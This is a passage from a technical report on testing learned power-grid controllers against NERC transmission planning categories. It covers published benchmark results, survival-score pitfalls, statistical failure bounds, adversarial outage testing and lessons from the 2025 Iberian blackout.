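| P0 (no outage) | Corrective action plan | Evaluate possible actions |
| P1 (one element) | Corrective action plan | Evaluate possible actions |
| P7 (shared tower or both direct-current poles) | Evaluate possible actions | Evaluate possible actions |

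The duty to "evaluate possible actions" is almost the same as the one for TPL-001's extreme events, but it has a wider trigger. It applies if the study finds that instability, uncontrolled separation or cascading could occur within an interconnection (a large synchronized grid). The corrective plans are a stronger requirement, since a planner can't just consider a fix and reject it.

The load-shedding rules in TPL-008-1 also differ from those in TPL-001. In a benchmark case, planners may not rely on shedding load in P0, except as an interim measure when circumstances beyond their control delay a fix. They may rely on it in P1 if they document the alternatives and seek feedback from the regulators responsible for retail service. *Reliability Standard TPL-008-1* (Kang, 2025), a presentation by an ERCOT engineer, describes shedding in P1 as a last resort. A policy that sheds 80 MW after losing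 one line would fail P1 under TPL-001, where even an approved exception allows at most 75 MW, but it could be part of a valid plan under TPL-008-1. Testers who report a P1 result in extreme heat therefore have to state which standard's rule they used.

The requirements arrive in stages. ReliabilityFirst's *RF Compliance Program Update Letter* (2026) lists the standard as effective on 1 April 2026, and NERC's *Implementation Plan Project 2023-07 Transmission System Planning Performance Requirements for Extreme Weather* (2024) delays most of the work by two or four years:

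| Date | What planners must have in place |
|---|---|
| 1 April 2026 | An agreed division of responsibilities |
| 1 April 2028 | Benchmark events, planning cases, and criteria for voltage and instability |
| 1 April 2030 | The contingency studies, corrective plans and first complete assessment |

After that, planners must complete an assessment at least once every five calendar years. Kang says ERCOT plans to finish its first by December 2029. In Ontario, each stage starts three months later, on 1 July, according to IESO's *Ontario Enforcement Dates for TPL-008-1*.

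A utility's planners may therefore have no extreme-temperature cases for testing a controller in 2026. Once available, the cases will represent the grid at least six years ahead, so they will have the same drawback as the year-five models discussed earlier. The tester can instead take a severe heatwave and a severe cold spell from the weather records and apply their effects to the near-term model. This involves changing demand, equipment ratings and generator output together, and including the plant failures that tend to accompany such weather.

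In an extreme-heat test, the tester should give the policy the same ratings data it would receive in service, and judge the result against the hot-weather rating. Suppose a line can carry 100 MW on a mild day but only 90 MW in extreme heat, and the policy acts when loading reaches 95%. At 92 MW in extreme heat, the line is at about 102% of its real limit. If the policy's software still divides by 100 MW, the policy receives a loading of 92% and does nothing.

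## What published tests of learned controllers have covered

Most published tests of learned grid controllers run a simulated grid for days or weeks and count how long it keeps working. A TPL-001 study instead starts a new case for each outage. A line that trips during a simulated week, with everything else in service, resembles a P1 case, but most of Table 1 has no counterpart in the five studies compared here. Two of the five include no forced outages.

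The oldest of the five studies, *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training* (Pan, Lee and colleagues, 2021), trained a program to attack grid controllers by disconnecting lines. *RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark built with French, British and German grid operators. *PowerZooJax* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a set of power-system tasks that run entirely on a graphics processor, one of which is scheduling generators on a transmission grid. The other two are the studies of the 2026 topology controllers discussed earlier.

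| Study | Grid | Events | Cases | Measure | Result | Nearest categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan, Lee and colleagues | 14-bus, 118-bus | Lines cut at random or by a trained adversary | 10 scenarios, 3 trials | Reward, steps before blackout | 14-bus: 813 steps with no attack, 343 with random attacks | P0, P1 and P6 for lines |
| Marchesini and colleagues | 14-bus, 36-bus, 118-bus | Maintenance, plus random line outages on some larger grids | 5 training runs per method | Share of a month survived | 0.99 on 14-bus; 0.29 and 0.28 on larger grids with random outages | P0, P1 and P6 for lines |
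| Dogoulis and Cordy | 14-bus, 36-bus, 118-bus | Maintenance on 36-bus and 118-bus; up to three lines cut at once on 118-bus | 5 weeks per grid | Steps survived, out of 2,017 | 2,017, 1,774 and 435 | P0, P1 for lines, extreme events |
| Zetto and colleagues | 14-bus | Changing load and generation | 101 runs of 28 days | Share of steps survived | 98.43% | P0 |
| Pan, Liu and colleagues | 118-bus | Load raised 15%, or line ratings cut to 85% | 250 days per method and setting | Cost, overloads, reserve shortfalls | Overloads in 6% to 16% of steps for the safer learned policy | P0 with sensitivity cases |

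The researchers describe their events in their own terms, so the last column is a judgement about the closest NERC category. The first line outage an opponent causes resembles P1. A second outage resembles P6 only if the first line is still out and the controller has had time to adjust.

### The competitions and their rules

Much of this format comes from Learning to Run a Power Network, a series of competitions that the French grid operator RTE launched in 2019. As van der Sar and colleagues recount, controllers in the first round had to run a 14-bus grid for a month using only topology changes. The spring 2020 round moved to 36 substations and added planned maintenance. That summer, the organisers let controllers redispatch generators as well and added an opponent that attacked lines. A separate track used the full 118-bus grid and raised the share of renewable energy from 10% to 30%.

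In 2021, controllers could also raise an alarm to call for a human operator. If the grid then failed, a timely alarm earned points, and naming the right one of three areas earned more. A limited budget discouraged constant alarms. Scoring alarms makes sense for a controller that advises operators, but Table 1 gives no credit for predicting a failure. After an alarm, the case passes only if the operator fixes the problem within the time the ratings allow.

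The rules end a run when any load or generator becomes isolated, which is stricter than P1. The competition is more lenient in other respects, because the simulator controls voltage and balances generation with demand, so a controller can earn a perfect score without doing either.

A high place in the competition isn't necessarily evidence for machine learning. The runner-up in 2022 searched through topology actions by brute force, after its developers tried reinforcement learning and got no better results. The third-placed controller used no learning at all. A utility testing a learned topology policy could run a simple search program like these on the same cases. If the program does as well, the utility has little reason to accept a neural network that is harder to inspect.

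### What a survival score measures

Survival scores reward a controller for lasting longer, which is useful in training, but an average score doesn't reveal how many runs failed.

Dogoulis and Cordy's controller averaged 1,774 of 2,017 steps per week over five simulated weeks on the 36-bus grid, but this average doesn't show how many weeks it completed. The same average could come from four complete runs and one that failed on the third day, or from five runs that each ended about 20 hours early. The controller would have completed 80% of the weeks in the first case and none in the second.

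The 98.43% that Zetto and colleagues report is also the average share of steps survived, not the share of months that their controller completed. The controller survived an average of 7,937 out of 8,064 steps, with a standard deviation of 515. If every failed run ended equally early, those two numbers would imply that about six of the 101 runs failed, each nearly eight days before the end. The true pattern may be different.

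This result also averages the best performance from each of four training runs, so it is optimistic if the same scenarios were used both to pick the best point and to report the score. The paper's text says the test scenarios were held out from training, but a table caption calls them training scenarios. If the caption is right, the score is weak evidence about unfamiliar conditions. The comparison with doing nothing is more convincing. With no action, the grid survived only 10.5% of the steps, so the controller clearly learned or found something useful about relieving congestion on this grid.

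Dogoulis and Cordy's controller completed all five weeks on the 14-bus grid, but five runs are too few to show that it rarely fails. If the weeks are independent, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is 45% of weeks.

On the 118-bus grid, with its opponent, the same method lasted an average of 435 steps, or about 36 hours. A survival run ends when the controller fails, so such early failures leave most of the week untested, including any later peaks in load. In a P1 study, planners would record the failure and move on to the next case.

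The best controller in that comparison was a topology-only version of the 2023 competition winner, which lasted 718 steps, or two and a half days. Dogoulis and Cordy point out that their own method decides about 2.5 times faster. However, both take less than a tenth of a second on average, and the grid changes only every five minutes. For an acceptance test, surviving 65% longer is worth far more than saving a twentieth of a second. (Their method makes one change at a time where the benchmark permits several, which they say explains part of the gap.)

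### Why scores from different grids don't isolate the outages

Marchesini and colleagues tested several standard reinforcement-learning algorithms, with and without rules taken from operators' practice. On the 14-bus grid without an opponent, the best combination kept the grid running for 99% of a month. With random line outages, the best results were 29% of a month on the 36-bus grid and 28% on the 118-bus grid, or a little over eight days on each.

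These results don't show that the outages caused the drop. The benchmark also has a 118-bus grid with maintenance and no opponent, and the best score there was only 19%. The 118-bus version with the opponent differs in other ways too, with batteries and fewer loads. To measure the effect of outages, a tester would need to run the same grid through the same hours with and without them.

These low scores also understate what learning can do, because the researchers gave each algorithm at most 48 hours of computing time, and the versions with operators' rules completed far fewer training steps in that time. The results are good evidence that standard algorithms don't easily scale to larger grids, but much weaker evidence about how a controller that a company has spent a year developing would perform.

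The benchmark's choice of actions could matter more for P1. A single substation on the larger grids can have over 65,000 arrangements, so the researchers sampled actions, ranked them by how long the grid survived with each one, and kept the best, leaving 50 at the easiest level. An arrangement that helps only after one particular line fails might rank low and be excluded. If no remaining action cleared the resulting overload, the controller could not pass that case, however it was trained.

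### A high score with a failed P1 case

Suppose a grid has 20 lines, and the controller can handle the loss of any one of them except line 7. If line 7 fails during the two busiest hours of the day, line 9 overloads, the controller picks a bad switching action, and the grid collapses. Under TPL-001 this is a P1 failure, and the utility should reject the controller.

This controller scores 100% in a 28-day run without an opponent, because line 7 never fails. An opponent that disconnects one random line at a random time each day has a 1/20 × 2/24, or 1 in 240, chance per day of picking line 7 in the busy hours. Over 28 days, the chance of a collapse is about 11%. A collapse comes on average about halfway through the run, so the controller's expected survival score is still about 94%.

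A tester could easily find the fault by using the runs differently. They could save 100 states from across the day and remove each of the 20 lines, one at a time, from each state, which makes 2,000 short cases. About eight of the states would fall in the busy hours, and losing line 7 would cause a collapse in all eight. The tester could then report the line and the time of day, which an engineer needs to fix the problem.

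A controller can also fail P1 in a run that never collapses. In Marchesini and colleagues' benchmark, the simulator disconnects a line only after it has been overloaded for more than two steps. If an outage pushes a line to 130% of its rating and the controller brings it down to 90% within ten minutes, the run continues and the controller loses no survival points. But if the line's highest emergency rating is 120% of that rating, the case fails P1 no matter how quickly the loading came down. If the controller had been slower, the simulator would have disconnected the line, and the survival count would still have kept rising as long as everything else stayed connected.

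The benchmark's full reward penalises overloads, but it has the same weakness as the combined scores discussed earlier. The weakness is easy to see in the competition reward that Pan, Lee and colleagues used, which gives each step a fixed amount minus the cost of energy losses and redispatch, and gives nothing for a blackout. A controller that runs the grid cheaply can therefore outscore one that spends more on redispatch to keep the grid secure, unless a blackout happens during the test.

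### Stress tests without outages

Pan, Liu and colleagues measured cost and violations separately, which makes their results easier to compare with the standard. In their transmission task, a policy decides every half hour which of 54 generators to run and how much each should produce. The table gives the daily cost in ordinary conditions and the share of half-hour steps with an overloaded line.

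| Policy | Cost per day | Overloads, ordinary | Overloads, ratings at 85% | Overloads, load up 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, rewarded for low cost only | £1.58 million | 36% | 49% | 41% |
| Cheapest generators first | £2.89 million | 12% | 34% | 17% |
| Learned, with penalties for violations | £3.50 million | 6% | 16% | 9% |
| Every generator on | £4.34 million | 3% | 5% | 8% |

The policy in the first row has the lowest cost but is the least safe in every setting. The policy in the third row learned with penalties that increase while violations continue. It cut overloads by about five-sixths in ordinary conditions, at more than twice the cost.

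None of the four would pass P0, since these overloads occur with every line in service. A better policy might not have avoided all of them, because some remained even with every generator on. A tester would need to check whether any permitted schedule could clear those. If none could, the model would need correcting before anyone used it to judge a controller.

The load increase closely resembles a TPL-001 sensitivity case. Cutting the ratings to 85% is more like testing on a very hot day. Both settings are worth copying, but they don't replace contingencies. A policy might handle 15% more load because the extra flow spreads across many lines, then fail when one outage shifts a smaller amount of power onto a single line.

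The task also requires running generators to have at least 5% more capacity than demand. The cost-only policy fell short in 7% of steps, while the penalised one never did. This requirement is related to P1 for generators but is much easier to satisfy. With 4,000 MW of demand, the 5% reserve is 200 MW, which would not cover the loss of a 300 MW unit. The check also doesn't cover whether the lines could carry the replacement power. The policy receives a perfect forecast of total load for the next two hours, so it would probably do somewhat worse in service.

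Adding penalties during training doesn't reliably produce a safer controller. Marchesini and colleagues tried a similar method for topology control on the 14-bus grid, but the penalised policies performed poorly and had more severe overloads than the unconstrained ones. The researchers suggest that the algorithm had trouble learning to run the grid at all under the constraints. The two tasks differ too much to say which result is more typical, but the penalised policy failed to meet its overload limit in both studies. A utility shouldn't accept a claim of "safety-constrained training" in place of test results.

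### Random outages and trained adversaries

Most attacks by a random opponent cause outages that the controller can handle, so Pan, Lee and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train the opponent. The opponent observes the state of the grid, chooses which line to disconnect, and earns more reward when the controller earns less. It can attack only once in a set number of steps, because constant attacks would black out the grid whatever the controller did.

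Researchers tested random attacks, trained adversaries and other attack methods on winning controllers from the competitions. On the 14-bus grid, random attacks reduced one winner's average reward by 74% and its survival from 813 steps to 343. On the 118-bus grid, they reduced the same design's survival from 738 steps to 55. The researchers report that their trained adversaries reduced the winners' performance by over 90% and did much better than the other attack methods. Since random attacks had already cut survival on the larger grid by 93%, the figure of over 90% alone doesn't show how much more damage the trained adversaries did there.

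A trained adversary can learn which line to disconnect and when to cause damage, such as just after the controller has rearranged a nearby substation. The researchers also trained an adversary against one controller and used it successfully against others. They concluded that it had learned about weaknesses with physical consequences for the grid, not just the quirks of one neural network. A tester could therefore start with an adversary trained against an older controller, although one trained against the new controller may find more failures.

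In the same study, the researchers also used the adversary for defence, by further training an already trained controller while a fixed adversary attacked it. They report large improvements both under attack and in normal operation, but the controller may have learned to resist only that particular adversary. For an acceptance test, someone other than the developer should therefore train a new adversary, without giving the developer access to it.

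In later work, the opponents cause more severe outages but do not always choose them more strategically. Dogoulis and Cordy's 118-bus test allows three lines to go out in one step, and the opponent in the dual-policy study targets heavily loaded lines. Marchesini and colleagues still use random outages, but they say future benchmarks should stop relying on them for N-1 testing. They recommend testing every single-element failure, using adversaries tailored to the controller, or both.

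Exhaustive and adversarial testing suit different problems, which is the case for doing both. From a saved operating state, a tester can run each outage individually without an adversary. Over a month of five-minute steps, however, the 118-bus grid has about 1.5 million combinations of line and time, and roughly a trillion ways to choose two outages in sequence. An adversary can search for harmful sequences when there are too many to test exhaustively. Any failure it finds is real, at least in the simulator, and the tester can add it to the fixed list of cases. If it finds none, the controller may be robust or the adversary may be poorly trained, so the tester should not count a failed attack as a pass.

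### Categories without a match

None of the five studies describes forcing a generator out of service. That leaves half of the common single failures in P1 untested, along with all of P3. These cases would also pose a new kind of problem for controllers that only change topology, because losing a generator changes where power comes from as well as which lines carry it.

An opponent that disconnects individual lines doesn't reproduce P2, P4 or P5 contingencies either. It could disconnect the same lines by chance, but it wouldn't remove the transformer or bus section that goes out with them.

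Dogoulis and Cordy's opponent can take out several lines at once, but it can almost never produce a P7 event, the loss of two circuits on the same towers. Their benchmark divides the grid into three areas and allows at most one attacked line in each, and two circuits on the same towers usually lie in the same area. The opponent can remove three distant lines in the same five minutes, which is an extreme event in TPL-001 and much less likely than a tower collapse.

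None of the studies tests the stability part of P1 to P7. Four use simulators with five-minute steps, and Pan, Liu and colleagues' transmission task uses half-hour steps and a linear model without voltages. The decision-transformer study doesn't test stability either, because its simulator was designed to keep supply and demand in balance.

A developer therefore can't cite any of these scores as evidence for a learned load-shedding policy. Tools for a more suitable test exist, such as ANDES-Gym, which Pan, Liu and colleagues list as a reinforcement-learning environment that supports dynamic simulation. For each fault, a useful report would give the clearing time, the lowest voltage after clearing, the time to recovery and the megawatts shed, both with the learned controller and with the relays it would replace.

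## What passing every category would and would not show

If a learned controller passes every case in P0 to P7, its tester can claim at most that the grid with this version of the controller met the requirements for the tested events, in the models used and from the operating states tested.

Passing every category would be much better evidence than any of the published tests described earlier provides, since none of them covers all the categories. Even a thousand passes would not show that the controller can handle untested cases, although one collapse in a P1 case is enough to reject it.

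Earlier sections covered two limits of this claim. Real equipment may not behave like its model, and a grid can pass without any help from the controller. The other limits concern the operating states, events and controller version tested.

### How low a failure rate the test can show

Suppose a tester draws n cases independently and at random, and the controller has the same chance p of failing each one. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance drops to 5%:

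**(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n**

This is the zero-failure case of the Clopper-Pearson limit, the exact binomial bound that Manoharan uses in his audits.

| Random cases with no failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 60 | 5% |
| 240 | 1.25% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

A utility with 100 outages a year would have slightly more than one failure a year at a failure rate of 1.25%, and one a century at 0.01%. The true rate may be far below the bound, but the test can't show that.

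The 240 single outages on the 118-bus network are all the line, transformer and generator outages there are, so treating them as a random sample would count too many cases. Once the tester has run them all from one operating state, sampling uncertainty remains only about other states.

Runs that start from the same state share its load, generation and layout, so they tend to fail together. The number of independent cases is therefore closer to the number of randomly chosen states than to the number of runs. The mix of 100 states suggested earlier includes 60 chosen at random, which gives a bound of 3/60, or 5%. Running all 240 from each of the 100 states gives 24,000 runs, but treating them as independent would produce a misleadingly low bound of 0.0125%. With a 5% bound, the controller could pass everything and still be unable to handle some single outage during about 440 hours of the year.

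Reducing this to 0.1%, or about nine hours a year, takes 3,000 random states and 720,000 single-outage runs. If each run takes 0.1 seconds, one processor can finish them in 20 hours. If each is a stability run that takes 30 seconds, 32 processors would need about eight days. This is practical for single outages, so a utility has little reason to test only 60 states.

The bound also applies only to the population of states that the tester sampled, so a bound based on last year's records applies only to last year's grid. The screening threshold that Manoharan calibrated on past operating states failed for this reason once the grid came under more stress.

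### Severe cases and neighbouring states

Planners choose contingencies for their severity, not at random, so the 3/n upper bound on the failure rate doesn't apply to their lists. As evidence of a network's strength, passing these severe cases can reasonably count for more than passing random ones. For a learned policy, it counts for more only if the policy's failures are concentrated in the cases that planners consider severe.

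The 118-bus network has 47,316 outage pairs. A controller could pass all 300 that a planner lists as most severe and still fail 200 of the others. A random sample of 300 pairs would have about a 72% chance of including at least one of those failures, but it would probably leave out most of the pairs that could black out a city. The tester therefore needs both the list and a random sample, and should report the results separately.

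A controller can also pass at two operating states and fail between them. Suppose a city imports 400 MW in one test and 420 MW in another, and the controller has two switching actions available. Action A keeps every line within its rating for imports up to 410 MW, and action B does so from 405 MW upwards. If the policy changes from A to B at 414 MW, it passes both tests but fails everywhere between 410 and 414 MW.

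A tester can look for such gaps with little computation. The policy chose different actions at 400 and 420 MW, so it must switch somewhere in between, and halving the interval eight times locates the switch to within 0.1 MW. A full simulation just below the switch then exposes the failure. However, this search works only along the line between two tested states, and it can miss a policy that changes to a third action and back.

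### When the developer has seen the test

Table 1 is public, and a developer who also has the planner's files can train on the exact test cases. With 240 single outages and six operating states, there are only 1,440 cases. Each produces slightly different measurements, so a large neural network can learn a separate response to each. It would then pass all 1,440 without having learned anything that helps with a case outside that set.

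Pan and colleagues provide some indirect evidence on this. They further trained copies of a competition-winning design, each against one of three opponents. One opponent cut lines at random, one favoured heavily loaded lines, and one was a trained adversary. They then tested each version against all three. The table shows the average number of five-minute steps survived, out of 864.

| Opponent in further training | Tested with no opponent | Random | Favours loaded lines | Trained adversary |
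|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 738 | 65 | 44 | 46 |
| Random | 746 | 102 | 141 | 24 |
| Favours loaded lines | 776 | 91 | 108 | 39 |
| Trained adversary | 864 | 308 | 419 | 333 |

Training on random outages helped against both kinds of random opponent, but not against the trained adversary. Survival there fell from 46 steps to 24. With standard errors of about ten steps the fall could be chance, but there is no sign that the improvement carried over. The last row is more encouraging, because training on deliberately harmful outages helped in every test. Practice on hard cases can clearly produce a better controller. It just means that the same cases can no longer measure how much better. (The experiment varied the kind of outage and didn't use a fixed list, so it doesn't directly show memorisation.)

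In the same study, two controllers swapped rank when an adversary was added, which is a risk for utilities that choose between controllers by score. With no opponent, the winner of a 2020 competition survived 790 steps and the third-placed agent 451. Although the adversary was trained on the third-placed agent, that agent lasted 186 steps against it and the winner only 118.

A developer knows in advance which elements a P1 test will remove, because P1 covers all of them. The utility can still withhold the operating states, fault locations, clearing times and the time between two outages. Someone other than the developer should sample these after the developer has frozen the policy.

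A developer whose controller fails a hidden case needs the details to fix it, and the case then becomes training data, so the next version needs fresh states. These prevent memorisation, but a weak controller can still pass by luck. A policy that fails in 3% of states has about a 5% chance of passing a test of 100 random states. If a developer submits 20 different versions, all equally weak, the chance that at least one passes is about 62%. Keeping that chance to 5% takes about 200 fresh states per attempt, so the utility should set the number of attempts in advance and choose the number of states to match.

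A policy must go through the whole test again after retraining. New weights should count as a material change to the grid under NERC's rule on reusing past studies, as should a new line, a closed power station or a new relay setting elsewhere.

Testing can also continue in service. Each night, the utility could pick one random state from that day and replay it with every single-element outage. A year without a failure would bound the share of states in which the controller fails at roughly 3/365, or 0.8%. The sample would also consist of states that the controller had helped to create. Manoharan draws a new audit sample for every control window for much the same reason.

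### What the Iberian blackout shows about contingency lists

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power after voltages rose too high. *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), a summary by ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, calls it the first blackout of its kind. An expert panel published its final report in March 2026.

The grid appears to have been N-1 secure before the blackout of 28 April 2025. Digital Substation, a trade publication, reports in its summary of the expert panel's findings that all the operators' coordination calculations showed N-1 security through the morning. This is a secondary account, and the panel's own media briefing, ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), doesn't mention N-1. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish system operator, had already concluded that the circumstances "far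 exceeded the N-1 safety criterion". That is consistent with Digital Substation's account, though Red Eléctrica has an interest in the conclusion because it implies that the company met its own obligation. N-1 security is a weaker condition than passing P0 to P7, since it covers little beyond P0 and P1.

Oscillations began in the half hour before the collapse. Operators damped them by reducing exports and reconnecting lines, but this raised the voltage, which ENTSO-E says was still within the operating range. At 12:32, large renewable plants began to reduce their output by about 500 MW. These plants had helped hold the voltage down by absorbing reactive power, and because they ran at a fixed power factor, that absorption fell in proportion to their output. *The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025) estimates that the reduction removed about 100 MVAr of reactive power absorption.

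At 12:32:57, overvoltage protection tripped a transformer near Granada, disconnecting 355 MW of generation and removing 165 MVAr of reactive power absorption. Nineteen seconds later, 727 MW disconnected near Badajoz, and 928 MW followed within two seconds. Each loss pushed the voltage higher and set off more trips. By 12:33:21, the Iberian Peninsula had lost synchronism with the rest of Europe and its AC lines to France had opened.

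A list of outages would be a poor way to find this sequence, which began with a change in output. No event in Table 1 of TPL-001-5.1 corresponds to several plants ramping down together. Albustami and Taha reproduced the mechanism on a synthetic 2,000-bus network by reducing the plants' output by 708 MW over 48 seconds, without forcing any equipment out. The first plant tripped after 15 seconds, and the affected area separated from the rest of the grid four seconds later. When the plants regulated voltage instead of holding a fixed power factor, none tripped.

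The researchers had to stress the model heavily to get this result, for example by making the area's connections to its neighbours 15 times weaker. In 57 simulations of the less stressed grid and its variants, the area never separated. The study is therefore good evidence that a grid can collapse this way without an initial outage, but it doesn't show how likely that is.

Ordinary N-1 software also doesn't check voltage where the relays that mattered measured it. Albustami and Taha explain that it checks the transmission network, while many overvoltage relays measure voltage inside a plant or behind its transformer. Just before the Granada trip, the 400 kV network there was at 417.9 kV, below even the 420 kV limit that applies in most of Europe. Spain allowed up to 435 kV, and Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* notes that some generators were required to stay connected only up to 435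 kV. A grid could therefore be within its limits and still have almost no margin before its generators began to disconnect.

TPL-001-5.1 has some of the same gaps. It explicitly requires planners to trip generators in simulations when voltage falls too low, but has no matching rule for high voltage. The general duty to simulate protection should cover overvoltage relays, provided the planner has their settings. The required criteria for voltage recovery must include a low-voltage level but need not include a high one. Time limits can also keep a problem from being counted. *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026), which reproduces part of the panel's report, states that Spain's voltage was above 1.1 pu for 16 seconds. The European incident scale counts only excursions longer than 30 seconds, so this one did not count as a voltage violation.

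These gaps matter for learned controllers because several of their usual actions raise voltage. A topology policy might reconnect a line to relieve an overload, much as the operators did to damp the oscillations. A load-shedding policy removes demand, and in Albustami and Taha's less stressed cases, 18 of 32 load disconnections raised the voltage at a plant to the level at which its relay operates. A controller trained on line loadings could learn to use up the voltage margin and still pass every steady-state case.

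A tester can extend the list with output ramps, line energisations, reactor switching and load disconnections, and add overvoltage relays to the model. Albustami and Taha simulated a 53-event list of this kind in about 15 minutes on one processor core, so 100 operating states would take about a day. But they note that their method also covers only the events in its library. The tester can draw further cases from the utility's own trip records. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) found that overvoltage protection in Spain had frequently disconnected generation and demand before the blackout.

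The North American incident described earlier, in which about 1,500 MW of data-centre load disconnected, shows a different gap. It started with a fault on a 230 kV line, which is an ordinary P1 event. A planner simulating that fault could remove the line, find every loading and voltage acceptable, and record a pass, but the real grid lost the line and the data-centre load together. No planning event in Table 1 starts with the loss of a large load, and the nearest entry, the loss of a major load centre, is an extreme event. A controller could therefore pass the P1 case for that line without being tested on the loss of load.

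### Whether conventional controls face the same standard

Utilities already depend on many controls that nobody has tested in 30,000 random states. Planners simulate how these devices are expected to operate during a list of severe events, and they can reuse the results for years. If this is enough for conventional equipment, it would seem to be enough for a learned policy that passes the same cases. A stricter rule for learned policies could also keep a worse conventional control in service, and an outage does customers the same harm whether a relay or a neural network causes it.

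Engineers can inspect a conventional control's logic, so they learn more from each test of it than from a test of a learned policy. For example, suppose a relay disconnects a block of customers when voltage stays below 0.90 pu for 1.5 seconds. An engineer can test it just above and just below each setting, which takes four tests. If these were four random cases, passing them all would show only that the failure rate is below 53%, with 95% confidence. But the engineer knows that the relay contains only a threshold and a timer, so the four tests show how a working relay responds to any voltage dip. Four tests of a learned policy with 200 inputs show almost nothing about how it responds to other cases, because nobody knows in advance where its response changes.

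This is a good reply, but it applies more to the device than to the grid around it. An engineer could understand each relay perfectly and still need a simulation to find out how many plants would trip. Every plant relay in Albustami and Taha's simulation was a simple threshold and timer. Before the area separated, 16 plants tripped with a one-second delay and 26 with a 50-millisecond delay. Starting with 0.03 pu of voltage margin instead of 0.01 reduced the number to four.

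Being able to inspect settings also helps only if someone does so. Digital Substation reports that at least ten trips during the blackout broke the applicable requirements. Some plants disconnected instantly when a time delay would have let a brief voltage spike pass, according to Power Magazine, and some generators' voltage-control settings seemed to be the manufacturer's defaults. Nobody had corrected these settings, although they could be read.

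A control can work as designed and still be wrong for the event. Power Magazine notes that automatic load shedding in Spain and Portugal met its requirements, but it was designed mainly for generation shortfalls, which lower the frequency, and couldn't stop a cascade driven by high voltage. An engineer who read the scheme's settings could have seen that it responded to frequency, but it is much harder to tell from a learned policy's weights which conditions it fails to respond to.

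Conventional designs also have a service record. A utility that has used the same relay for 20 years knows something about how it fails outside the test cases. A utility can start a record for a learned policy by running it alongside the existing control without letting it act, but each retraining largely resets that record.

Both kinds of control should meet the same performance requirements, as the objection says, but the number of tests each needs should depend on how much of its behaviour engineers can establish without running the grid simulation. This varies a lot among learned policies. A policy with four inputs, each divided into 50 levels, has 6.25 million input combinations, and a computer can list its action for each within minutes. If the policy also has a fixed cap on load shedding, it might need little more testing than a relay. A policy that takes in hundreds of measurements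 and can rearrange any substation needs to be tested on the thousands of random states, and so does a conventional optimisation program whose choices are just as hard to predict.
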